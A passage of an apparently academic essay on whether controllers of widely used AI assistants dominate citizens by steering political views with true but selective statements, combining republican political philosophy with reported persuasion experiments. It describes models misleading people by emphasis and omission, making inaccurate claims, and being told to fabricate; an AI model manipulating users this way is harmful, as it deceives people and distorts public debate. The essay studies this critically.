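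That answer removes much of the difference between the two views, but they still disagree about the master whose goodwill would survive any insult. Carter and Kramer can say that his slave is very nearly free, while republicans can say that the slave isn't free at all. Neither side seems able to prove the other wrong, because they disagree about whether a person's prospects or their standing matters. In practice the probability is also hard to know. The estimate of one in a thousand assumes that the master won't change, fall into debt or leave the estate to a crueller son. So even someone who cares only about probability has reason to prefer a legal limit on the master's power over trust in his character.

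### Which possible interferences count

If unused power is enough for domination, far too many people may count as dominating others. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but never would. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman adds people with a natural gift for persuasion, who could talk the gullible out of their savings. It would be absurd for a state to restrain people simply for being strong or eloquent. Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination, but on that view the kind master no longer dominates anyone.

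Most republicans instead narrow what counts as a power to interfere. The giant could assault a neighbour, but in a society with working courts he couldn't do so with impunity. Laws against abuse similarly reduce the power of parents and carers, although abuse remains possible. Parents still have a good deal of arbitrary power. Republicans can accept this because non-domination is one good among others, and removing all parental power might destroy family life.

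Distant power-holders pose a harder problem. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order during the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus found it absurd to say that he, who knew nothing of the general, became freer when the general gave up the missiles. For Pettit, the mere possibility of interference counts when someone already has the power to interfere, but a power that has yet to form counts only if the threat is sufficiently likely. This distinction doesn't obviously rule out the general, because his missiles already work.

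Lovett and Christopher McCammon would say the general does not dominate the people he could kill, because he has no social relationship with them and they never take him into account when deciding what to do. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects this and accepts that he does dominate them, since people can depend on someone they have never heard of. That is probably the more consistent position for anyone who, like Pettit, allows for hidden manipulation. It also makes the example look less absurd, because the sensible response is to ask why nobody supervises the general's missiles.

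Other republicans look at the source of the power. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke argues that whether a mugger dominates his victim depends on the social structure around the mugger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he can do what he likes to his victim, but law and custom still allow others to own him. On Gädeke's view, he has only an opportunity to interfere, which is not domination. Pettit counts a mugger's power as temporary domination.

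### Whether anyone could be free

These limits all concern a single power-holder. Groups are a greater problem for the theory, because some set of other people could always overpower any individual if they joined forces. Critics including Simpson and the philosopher Niko Kolodny argue that if this possibility is enough for domination, nobody could ever be free.

Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them could overpower him together, but none could do it alone. If one master is eager to attack and the other two are kind, the slave depends on both kind masters refusing to join the attack. If the eager master becomes kind too, the slave is safer, because two people would have to change their minds rather than one. But he still depends on the masters' goodwill and still has reason to flatter them, so Simpson concludes that they dominate him in both situations.

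His realistic example is a Dalit man, at the bottom of the caste system, who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. In one version, an angry Brahmin is looking for someone to help attack him. In the other, every villager has come to reject caste, and the man draws his water without worrying about danger. Only the villagers' convictions differ between the two versions, and Pettit doesn't accept convictions as a safeguard in the case of the kind master.

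Pettit's natural reply is that unorganised people have no actual power. A professor's students could in theory drive the professor from the room, but they are not a group that can form and carry out such a plan. Simpson answers that republicans need unorganised people to have actual power, because Pettit relies on citizens' readiness to resist, in the last resort by revolution, to keep the state from dominating them. Those citizens are no more organised than the students. If unorganised people have the power to check a government, they also have the power to crush any individual among them, and if they lack that power, the government dominates everyone.

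Kolodny had suggested a test that republicans might use to escape, though he didn't endorse it. Under this test, an agent has the power to interfere if the interference would happen when that agent decided to interfere and everyone else's intentions stayed the same. None of the three kind masters passes this test, so none of them dominates the slave. But Simpson points out that the test gives the wrong answer about holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to save a drowning swimmer. None of them could do it alone, but together they plainly have the power to do it.

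In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply that Simpson's argument fails. One reason, which Pettit gives in his later essay, is that the people's power depends on general support, which they can muster for complaints against a government but not for an attack on a particular citizen. This is plausible where citizens see one another as equals, but members of a hated minority would have less reason to believe it.

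Lovett draws the line at what he calls a latent team, a group that has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to. The students are not a latent team, because a student who charged the lectern could not expect the others to follow. But when a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, any diner who objects can count on the staff and the other diners to help throw him out, and he knows it. Ingham and Lovett (2019) address the same dilemma about possible coordination in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*. *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability* (Jafarov and Huseynli, 2022) describes their solution as a more moderate idea of freedom that depends on whether a possible interference is ignorable, as it is for the professor but not for the homeless man.

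This makes freedom possible again, but it means conceding to Simpson that freedom depends partly on other people's attitudes. The Dalit in the reformed village can ignore his neighbours mainly because of what they believe. Simpson accepts this and thinks that freedom requires civic virtue, as older republicans believed. Lovett's side can reply that one villager who returns to the old prejudice can do little without help, whereas a master who changes his mind can act immediately. Limiting the theory to organised groups and latent teams would therefore answer the impossibility objection, and the theory would still cover employers, governments and companies, which are already organised in a way that the villagers are not.

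Kolodny prefers to start from a different complaint, which he calls subordination. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), a reply to Kolodny's book, Pettit notes that they agree that it is important to have no other individual as master. They disagree about whether this ideal is a kind of freedom.

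## Whether truthful persuasion can dominate

The charge that the company in the wealth-tax case dominates its users rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The controllers of a widely used model can shift many citizens' political judgements using true statements alone.
2. That capacity is a power to interfere, either with the choices of individual citizens or with how citizens govern themselves together.
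3. Controllers hold this power at will and with impunity.

So the controllers of a widely used model dominate citizens.

Experiments can test premise 1, and premise 3 depends on what laws, rivals and contracts restrain controllers. Premise 2 is the philosophical one and the easiest to reject. If it is false, a controller could sway half the electorate and answer to nobody without dominating anyone. Unchecked power is domination only if it is a power to interfere with people. An unchecked power to send strangers birthday cards, for example, isn't domination because sending a card doesn't interfere with anyone.

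### The objection that reasons take nothing away

Suppose Maria has no view on the wealth tax, and the assistant tells her that valuing private companies every year is expensive. She can still support or oppose the tax, just as she could before. She can decide that the expense is worth it, look for evidence on the other side, or ignore the point. An employer who threatens to sack her if she votes for the tax changes the consequences of her vote, whereas the assistant has only changed what she knows, which if anything leaves her better placed to decide.

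McKenna similarly argues that being persuaded by a chatbot can be rational. If a chatbot offers good arguments for lowering taxes on the rich, and a user thinks them over and becomes less confident that those taxes should rise, the user is updating on new evidence, and it's hard to see what would be irrational about that. Most people can't work out most political questions alone. A well-informed and trustworthy friend might be a better guide than a chatbot, but such friends are scarce, and an ill-informed friend is a worse guide than the chatbot. McKenna also notes that people are alert to signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't care about their interests, which helps explain why propaganda and marketing usually have small effects.

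*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* is more pessimistic, arguing that highly persuasive AI-generated arguments would weaken people's justification for any belief they form through argument. But it assumes systems that are far more persuasive than humans and not reliably truthful. If a system can argue just as convincingly for falsehoods, a convincing argument from it is weak evidence for its conclusion. This problem is smaller when every statement is true, but it remains because a model can often use true statements to build a convincing case for either side of a question.

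Republicans have a further reason to take the objection seriously. Pettit thinks citizens control their government largely by challenging it in public. As the political theorist Ugur Aytac explains in *Digital Domination: Social Media and Contestatory Democracy*, this requires people to offer one another reasons they can expect others to find relevant. Over time these exchanges produce shared norms, and proposals that violate the norms drop off the agenda. If giving people reasons were interference, the process meant to protect citizens from domination would itself consist of interference.

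### Where Pettit puts reasons, deception and manipulation

In his 2024 essay, Pettit describes three ways to hinder a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a penalized version, or misrepresenting it. Someone might hinder a voter by closing the polling station, fining people who vote, or giving out the wrong date. Ordinary rewards don't hinder a choice because the person can turn them down and still have the original option.

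Giving someone true reasons isn't on this list. It doesn't remove or penalise any option, so it could interfere only by misrepresenting one. For Pettit, an option is misrepresented when someone is misled about whether it is available or what it is like. Deception can do this, and so can manipulating how a person perceives or understands the option.

This definition depends on whether the person ends up misled, and a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Daphne misled Charles with four true statements about the shop. The wealth-tax assistant misleads Maria if she comes away believing that there is little to say for the tax. Pettit's definition therefore covers much accurate persuasion, provided the controller more or less intends to mislead. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes, among its examples of what someone might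 try after reasons have failed, exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating those of another, both of which an assistant can do through emphasis alone.

This answers part of the objection. Maria can't weigh considerations she doesn't know are missing, even though she is free to reject the ones she hears.

But accurate persuasion doesn't have to mislead. The student who asked for the strongest arguments against the tax knew that they were one-sided. It is even harder to say whether the company interferes with the citizen in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who knows the company's disclosure rule. The citizen's decisions are no worse than they would be with no reports, but worse than they would be with full information, so whether the company has worsened the citizen's situation depends on which baseline we use.

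Pettit's pharmacist example suggests that the baseline is what people can normally expect. People don't expect a lobbyist to volunteer the other side's best evidence, but they do expect something like that from a general-purpose assistant that offers to answer their questions. The same selection of facts could therefore be interference from the assistant but ordinary advocacy from the lobbyist. A company could lower the baseline by telling users plainly that its assistant opposes the tax. That seems the right result, since users would then know to look elsewhere for the case in favour.

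It also matters whether people can get information elsewhere. Aytac quotes an earlier work in which Pettit says that if you depend on me for the resources you need to choose an option, I dominate you. Information is one such resource. In the 2024 essay, Pettit lists a lack of information, alongside ill health and poverty, among the things that can undermine a person's capacity to choose. An assistant that informs people therefore gives them a capacity they lacked, but someone who relies on it alone for information about an obscure local election depends on whoever controls it.

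### Truthfulness as something the controller can reverse

A republican can accept that honest, balanced answers interfere with nobody and still defend premise 2. The kind master and the doorkeeper who leaves every door open both have what Pettit calls standby control. Whoever controls a scrupulously fair assistant has it too, because Maria gets fair answers only as long as the controller is willing to let her have them.

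This reply moves the complaint from truthful persuasion to the power to mislead, which nearly everyone has to some degree. Maria's sister could mislead her about the tax. But the sister doesn't dominate her, because Maria can check what she says, ask other people and stop trusting her, and the sister would be sorry to lose that trust. So the reply only works when such checks don't limit the power to mislead.

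Controllers come closer to having that power when they stick to the truth. A controller that orders its model to lie takes a risk, because journalists can test false statements and users may leave. Selective disclosure is much less risky. A perfectly enforced law against false statements by AI models would therefore stop controllers from using lies but still let them disclose facts selectively, which is safer for them. So premise 2 is better supported by the possibility that a fair assistant might start disclosing facts selectively than by the possibility that a truthful one might start lying.

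### The marketplace of arguments

A different reply concerns more than the individual user. McKenna points out that nobody can think of every argument on a public question, so people depend on a common supply from friends, newspapers, think tanks and universities. Ideally this supply is representative, meaning it contains the central arguments on every side and a proportionate number of weaker ones.

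AI could distort this supply for two reasons. The owner of a capable model can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes, whereas human contributors need time to develop an argument and find somewhere to publish it. And very few companies have the money, infrastructure and skills to build a leading model. McKenna compares the models to the Sophists of ancient Greece, teachers of rhetoric with a reputation for arguing whichever side paid. A model will also argue for almost anything on request, but the company that runs it can use many copies at once and decide which causes they serve. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the company had good intentions and promoted only conclusions it believed.

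Suppose each of three million users hears two sound arguments against the wealth tax and one sound argument for it. Perhaps none of them is seriously misled, and each could give decent reasons for their view. But people would then repeat the same arguments in letters to newspapers, at dinner tables and in parliament, in roughly the same proportions, which one company would have chosen. John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. An individual can manage without understanding the other side if other people do, but a society needs at least some people who understand it. McKenna is unsure whether AI will lead to anything so bleak, since it isn't clear why people would stop arguing and investigating for themselves.

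This argument doesn't yet establish premise 2. McKenna's companies dominate the marketplace as a large supermarket dominates a town's food trade, but republicans mean something more specific by "dominate". There is also no neutral measure of a representative supply. McKenna imagines health officials who use chatbots to encourage people to take a new vaccine. People who think the vaccine's benefits outweigh its drawbacks will see useful information, while others will see an illegitimate campaign. If interfering meant departing from the correct balance of arguments, citizens would have to settle their political disagreements before they could say whether anyone had interfered. Republicans can avoid this problem by objecting to the company's unilateral control over the balance, whatever balance it chooses.

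### Domination of people as citizens

Aytac's work on social media connects this kind of control with domination. Aytac uses the term "quasi-public domination" for a private party's power over what people do as citizens. For example, a husband who has power over his wife's domestic life and can also curb her political rights dominates her as a citizen as well as a wife. Aytac thinks quasi-public domination is especially dangerous because it weakens the public contestation that keeps the state in check, and citizens can't rely on a state they don't control to protect them from anyone else.

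Social media companies have this power in two forms. They control speech directly by removing posts and suspending accounts, and their rules against things like hate speech leave them plenty of discretion. Aytac gives the example of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit whose Twitter account was suspended after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. The companies also control visibility, through algorithms that decide who sees what. An algorithm that promotes outrage to keep people scrolling makes reasoned exchange with opponents slower and more unpleasant. Aytac doesn't assume that calm discussion is always better. An algorithm that made it very hard to interact with like-minded people would also take away a choice about how to take part in politics.

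Both forms have counterparts in AI assistants. If an assistant drafts letters for only one side of the wealth-tax debate, the other side has to put more effort into speaking. If an assistant's search settings exclude a campaign group's website, that group is harder to find. In both examples, though, the controller affects people who are trying to say something, whereas Maria has only asked a question and is more like a newspaper reader.

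That is a problem for premise 2, because Aytac denies that newspapers and broadcasters dominate their audiences. Their owners may dominate journalists, and they have far more political influence than ordinary citizens, which harms democracy. But they don't directly control what citizens say or do. Similarly, a wealthy person with free time for politics has more influence than a poorer person with none, but doesn't dominate anyone by using that time. By this reasoning, truthful persuasion by an assistant would be unequal influence rather than domination.

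However, the line between speakers and audiences seems too sharp. People can't contest a decision if they don't know why anyone would object to it, so controlling what they hear also limits what they can say. Aytac's argument about visibility relies on much the same connection, because the algorithms change how people engage with opponents partly by changing which perspectives they come across. If choosing which posts people see can interfere with their role as citizens, so can choosing which considerations they hear. The share of the total supply that one party controls then matters. One newspaper among twenty can't keep an argument out of circulation, but a single assistant that over 40% of adults use might come closer.

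Another reason Aytac gives for treating social media differently from newspapers is that people stay on a social network because everyone else is there. A newspaper's advantage comes mostly from money, so public funding or pooled donations can create a rival. AI assistants fall somewhere in between. Maria can switch to another assistant without losing touch with anyone, but building a leading model takes far more money than starting a newspaper.

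Small shifts in each user's opinion don't defeat the argument either. Aytac discusses Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photos. Each removal may be a minor annoyance to the person affected, but thousands of them could reinforce existing norms about how women may appear in public. Similarly, shifts too small for any one voter to care about could change the outcome of a close vote.

### Whether wrongful persuasion is also interference

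Critics of the objection can also deny that reasons are as innocent as it assumes. Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make influence wrong:

- It interferes with the person's autonomy.
- It leads them into a mistake.
- It treats them as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It harms them.
- It comes from someone who lacks the standing to persuade them in that way.

They argue that rational persuasion can have any of these features, and is then wrong unless something more important justifies it.

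Mitchell and Douglas's main example of missing standing is Bertha, who has just discovered that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to continue the pregnancy. An acquaintance, Alice, immediately offers her excellent reasons for one of the options. Bertha wanted to think about the question by herself first, and Alice has made that harder, even though every reason may be true and Bertha is free to reject them all. The philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that advice given too early can intrude on a person's deliberation and express distrust in their judgement. Mitchell and Douglas add that advice given too late can be even more disrespectful, since it implies that the person has already decided badly.

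Bertha's case shows that true reasons can deprive someone of something, so the objection does not hold in every case. It is weaker evidence that controllers interfere with citizens. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax has invited an answer, and Mitchell and Douglas accept that timing would be less of a problem if Bertha had sought advice. Their complaint applies better to persuasion nobody asked for, such as the paragraph on the wealth tax in an answer about pensions.

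Wronging someone is also different from interfering with them in Pettit's sense. Leading people into a mistake is close to what he calls misrepresentation, and some violations of autonomy may also count as interference, but disrespecting people or lacking the standing to persuade them doesn't have to make their options worse. Alice may wrong Bertha with a tactless speech even though she has no power over Bertha. Mitchell and Douglas judge particular acts of persuasion, whereas domination is an ongoing relationship.

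### Teachers, newspaper owners and sealed models

If persuasive power were always a power to interfere, premise 2 would imply that many people dominate others when they obviously do not. A civics teacher might present both sides of every question fully and honestly, yet explain her own view so well that nearly all her pupils come to share it. After thirty years, most of the town might agree with her about tax, but it would be absurd to say that she had made the town less free.

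The narrower version of premise 2, about the power to mislead, gives a better result. The teacher has some of that power over children who trust her. But pupils compare notes, parents ask what she said, colleagues disagree with her, and the head teacher can sit in on her lessons. She couldn't mislead her pupils for long without someone noticing.

The owner of most of a country's newspapers is a harder case. Pettit accepts that everyone can be a free person even if only some people are influential enough to speak in the mass media. He also allows that freedom may require "some constraints on who controls those media". A republican could therefore accept that an argument against AI controllers also counts against such an owner. The argument would prove too much if it also condemned a newspaper with a well-known political line and plenty of rivals, but that kind of newspaper can't mislead its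 readers without being challenged.

Suppose a supplier seals an honest model so that nobody can ever alter it. The model is slightly biased against the wealth tax because its training texts were. It might change more minds than any press baron, but nobody controls its output. Pettit holds that only another agent's control makes a choice unfree in the strict sense, while impersonal obstacles reduce what people are able to choose. The sealed model's bias is an impersonal obstacle, so nobody dominates citizens through it, though they may end up badly informed and McKenna's marketplace may be lopsided.

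Hamilton reports a related argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think that government by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own. They add that the algorithm must not simply transmit its creators' will. If the supplier had deliberately built in the slant before sealing the model, users would still be living with the supplier's choice, but the supplier could no longer threaten to make the slant worse or offer to remove it.

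Finally, an identical model might have an owner who can alter it at any time but never has. Its conversations match the sealed model's word for word, so anyone who judges persuasion by the conversations alone will see no difference. But politicians, and any businesses or campaign groups that cared how the assistant described them, would have reason to stay on good terms with this owner. They would have no reason to flatter the sealed model's former owner. Republicans object to the same fear and deference in the kind master's household. Here they come from the owner's ability to change the model, since the two models are equally honest and persuasive.

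### What scale, privacy and one-way influence add

AI assistants differ from teachers and newspapers in how many people they reach, how visible their influence is and whether influence runs both ways. A bestselling author also reaches millions of people and doesn't interfere with them, so reach alone isn't enough for domination. Unlike the author, an assistant's controller can make a single edit that changes what millions of people hear in all their separate conversations. Mitchell and Douglas also observe that weak online persuasion can still sway many people, because a small proportion of a huge audience is a large number.

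Privacy makes the power harder to check. When a newspaper runs a slanted story, rival papers can read it and respond. If an assistant tells Maria about the cost of valuing companies and tells her neighbour about falling investment, each sees only their own conversation. Supporters of the tax can't answer arguments they don't know anyone is making. People also have innocent reasons to want privacy, since they may ask an assistant about things they'd be embarrassed to raise with a neighbour.

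The influence is one-way even though users can argue with an assistant, which they can't do with a newspaper. The assistant may concede the point, but the next user will probably get the original answer, and the controller hasn't had to listen to anyone. By contrast, a pupil who finds a flaw in a teacher's argument may change what the teacher says next year. Mitchell and Douglas quote the philosopher Sarah Buss, who thinks that a manipulator treats the victim as "a character in his plot", without the reciprocity that equals owe each other. The description fits a controller who sets out to persuade several million people, none of whom can influence the controller in return.

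These features make misleading presentations harder to detect and answer, so they mostly affect how serious the power is and whether its holder can use it with impunity. They don't turn a fair presentation of reasons into interference. If a town library ran an assistant, published its instructions and had a committee to hear complaints, the assistant would be much more like the teacher.

### The case that truthful persuasion is good for democracy

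Many people would welcome an assistant that changes minds with facts. Stafford (2025) makes the case for one in *Language models are persuasive*, drawing on two experiments published in late 2025, one on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and one on political issues in Britain. In the British study, the researchers told models to use various strategies, including psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values. The most persuasive strategy was to provide facts and evidence. Whatever strategy the models used, the amount of information they gave predicted how much they persuaded people. In the American election experiment, the models relied most often on politeness and evidence, though Stafford notes that their instructions had asked for a respectful, argument-based approach.

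Stafford sees this as good news about people as well as models. The models changed minds the way a well-prepared person would, without any uniquely persuasive wording. Even during the bitter 2024 US presidential campaign, participants listened to the models and changed their views a little. If evidence can still shift committed partisans, democracy is healthier than many people fear.

Cheaper persuasion may also help groups with little money. Conversation is an effective way to persuade people, but until recently it needed a human being on each side, which favoured parties that could pay canvassers and researchers. A tenants' group with six volunteers and no money for staff can now use a model to find the relevant law, draft a reply to the landlords' association and answer residents' questions at any hour. Wealthier groups can use the same tools, so the gap may not close. But a group with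 no researchers probably gains more from its first competent one than a group with ninety-nine gains from adding another.

Stafford expects two existing checks to limit abuse. Someone whom a model persuades one way will probably also meet persuasion the other way, especially during an election, and the influences that formed their original view will pull them back toward it. People will also learn to distrust models that turn out to be unreliable. Books can also be persuasive and full of lies, and societies have lived with them for centuries. Stafford thinks that in the long run the advantage lies with whoever's case best fits the truth.

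These checks work better against lies than against selective use of the truth. Users can catch a lying model and stop trusting it, but a model that leaves things out may never give them a reason to. Counter-persuasion is also much scarcer in a contest for county judge than in a presidential race, and it becomes less independent as more people get both sides of an argument from the same assistant. On a question like the wealth tax, both sides can argue truthfully, because each has many true considerations to draw on and they disagree partly about which matter more. The comparison with books is reassuring about facts and arguments as such, but less so about control of a model, because thousands of unconnected authors write books and no owner can revise every copy overnight. Stafford considers a pessimistic future in which rival camps compete to get the "right" facts into the models. He replies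 that something like this already happens, and that the value of facts won't fall to zero.

Even if Stafford is right that assistants leave citizens better informed overall, someone could still dominate those citizens. Aytac answers the parallel claim that social media companies can't dominate people to whom they have given a voice. A loan expands a borrower's options, often enormously, but it may also give the lender power to interfere with the choices it makes possible. Similarly, the tenants' group can do far more with the assistant than without it, but only as long as the supplier lets the assistant help tenants. Banning the assistant from political subjects would free the group from the supplier's discretion, but the group would lose its research help, much as ending all lending would free borrowers from their lenders. Borrowers usually do better under laws that let them keep the loan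 and limit what the lender can do to them.

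## How much influence the evidence shows

Premise 1 is that controllers can shift many citizens' judgements with true statements alone. Most of the experiments relevant to it measure how far a conversation with a model shifts the views of people who agreed to take part. A few also test whether the model's persuasion depends on falsehoods, and a field experiment from late 2026 examines what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes.

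### How far one conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

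The average setup moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points (pp), and by 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 pp, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 pp. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

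A controller can change most of what made a model more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundred times as much pretraining compute. The prompt to use facts and evidence, which Stafford singled out as the most persuasive, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just told models to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a controller wouldn't need to know much about Maria to persuade her.

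Outsiders can use some of the same methods. The researchers had a small open-weight model draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to about 9 pp, matching the older version of GPT-4o. A big supplier's advantage over outsiders may therefore come less from persuasive skill than from already having the users.

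Opinions about a presidential candidate are probably harder to move than opinions about a policy few people have considered. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), one of the two studies Stafford drew on, tested this during real campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and had instructions to fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences. Lin's team ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs and before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

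The models shifted candidate preferences in all three countries, and Lin and colleagues report larger effects than video adverts typically have. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that arguments about facts worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities, and that the models seemed most effective with people who opposed the candidate the model was promoting. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, which is rarely true of someone who asks an assistant a question.

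### AI against trained persuaders

These effects are hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on ten British policy questions. Participants chatted by text with a human or a model, without being told which. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, up to £1,000 for everyone except the random members of the public. The comparison group discussed something non-political with ChatGPT.

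| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
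| AI models | A prompt telling them to provide information | About 13 |

During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

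The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then gave the models a similar length limit and delay, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 pp, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6 pp. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated the models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much.

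A model that writes at human speed therefore seems to persuade about as well as a very good debater. This is close to McKenna's view that AI and humans are roughly equally persuasive. It also suggests that volume is one of the more important things a controller decides, though the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

In a fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to a model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the model raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either kind of conversation. Linch (2026) points out in *Current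 AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may tell us little about larger donations.

Changes in opinion lasted a little better. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 participants from the policy experiments for their views, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but the result fits the earlier studies, in which roughly a third of the effect remained after about a month.

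The decay of persuasive effects matters less to a controller than to a canvasser who meets each voter once, because an assistant's users come back and the controller can tilt its answers in the last week of a campaign. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Whether true statements are enough

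If much of the persuasion in these experiments came from false claims, a controller who stuck to the truth would lose much of its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims made in the conversations from their 2026 study and compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75).

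Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot after hearing inaccurate claims as after accurate ones.

We should expect the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 if listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, whether or not a persuader needs the false ones. Suppose one model makes 20 true claims, another makes 12 true and 8 false ones, and each moves its listeners by 10 pp. The total number of claims predicts both results perfectly, but the number of true claims doesn't, because it leaves out eight claims that listeners took to be true. Yet the first model moved its listeners just as far without saying anything false.

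These correlations also can't show what would happen if someone removed the false claims. The model might replace them with true ones and be just as persuasive, or it might not have enough true ones. It is unclear why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given person, or people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

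Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments are similarly ambiguous. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate, but the more persuasive setups were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive setups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all setups. The number of accurate claims therefore also rose, from about 5 to about 16 per conversation, so the extra persuasion could have come from either the accurate or the inaccurate claims.

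In one part of those experiments, the researchers tested falsehood more directly by telling a large version of Meta's Llama model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive. This suggests that the inaccuracies were a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

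In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With no rule about accuracy, the model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. For a separate group of 818 people, they told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against.

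Part of that drop came from the model not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In many of these, it laid out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the rule. Costello and colleagues say it seems to have misled people with true statements, by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side.

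This is good evidence that selective truth can persuade, although about 6% of the model's claims were still clearly false. It probably understates how persuasive a truthful model could be in ordinary politics. The researchers rated 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so the model had little true material to use when promoting them. It had plenty when arguing against them, and the truth rule barely reduced its persuasiveness. Both sides of a question like the wealth tax have plenty of true material, so a truth rule should reduce either side's persuasiveness less than it did for the model promoting conspiracies. A direct test would randomly impose the same rule on models that argue about such a question.

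Lin's election experiments come fairly close to testing truthful persuasion, since the models were told to be truthful and still moved voters. But they made some inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warn that gaps in models' knowledge can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when the models are told to be truthful.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that true evidence alone could make a sufficiently intelligent model far more persuasive than any human. The model would look for an action that benefits both the listener and its deployer, then show the listener why it is worth taking. This could work well for selling insurance. It is less useful in the wealth-tax case, because the company's interests may conflict with those of many of its users. If the full truth would make those users support the tax, the company has to rely on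 selecting which facts they see.

Two other results from the conspiracy experiments apply less well to accurate persuasion. After the unrestricted model had promoted a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. A truthful but one-sided assistant makes no false claims to rebut, so anyone correcting it would have to work out what it had left out. People whom a model had persuaded were also not much more willing to post in support of the theory. But someone who hesitates to post about chemtrails may be willing to repeat a true fact about tax, so slanted but accurate arguments could still spread into public debate.

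### Eight weeks of ordinary use

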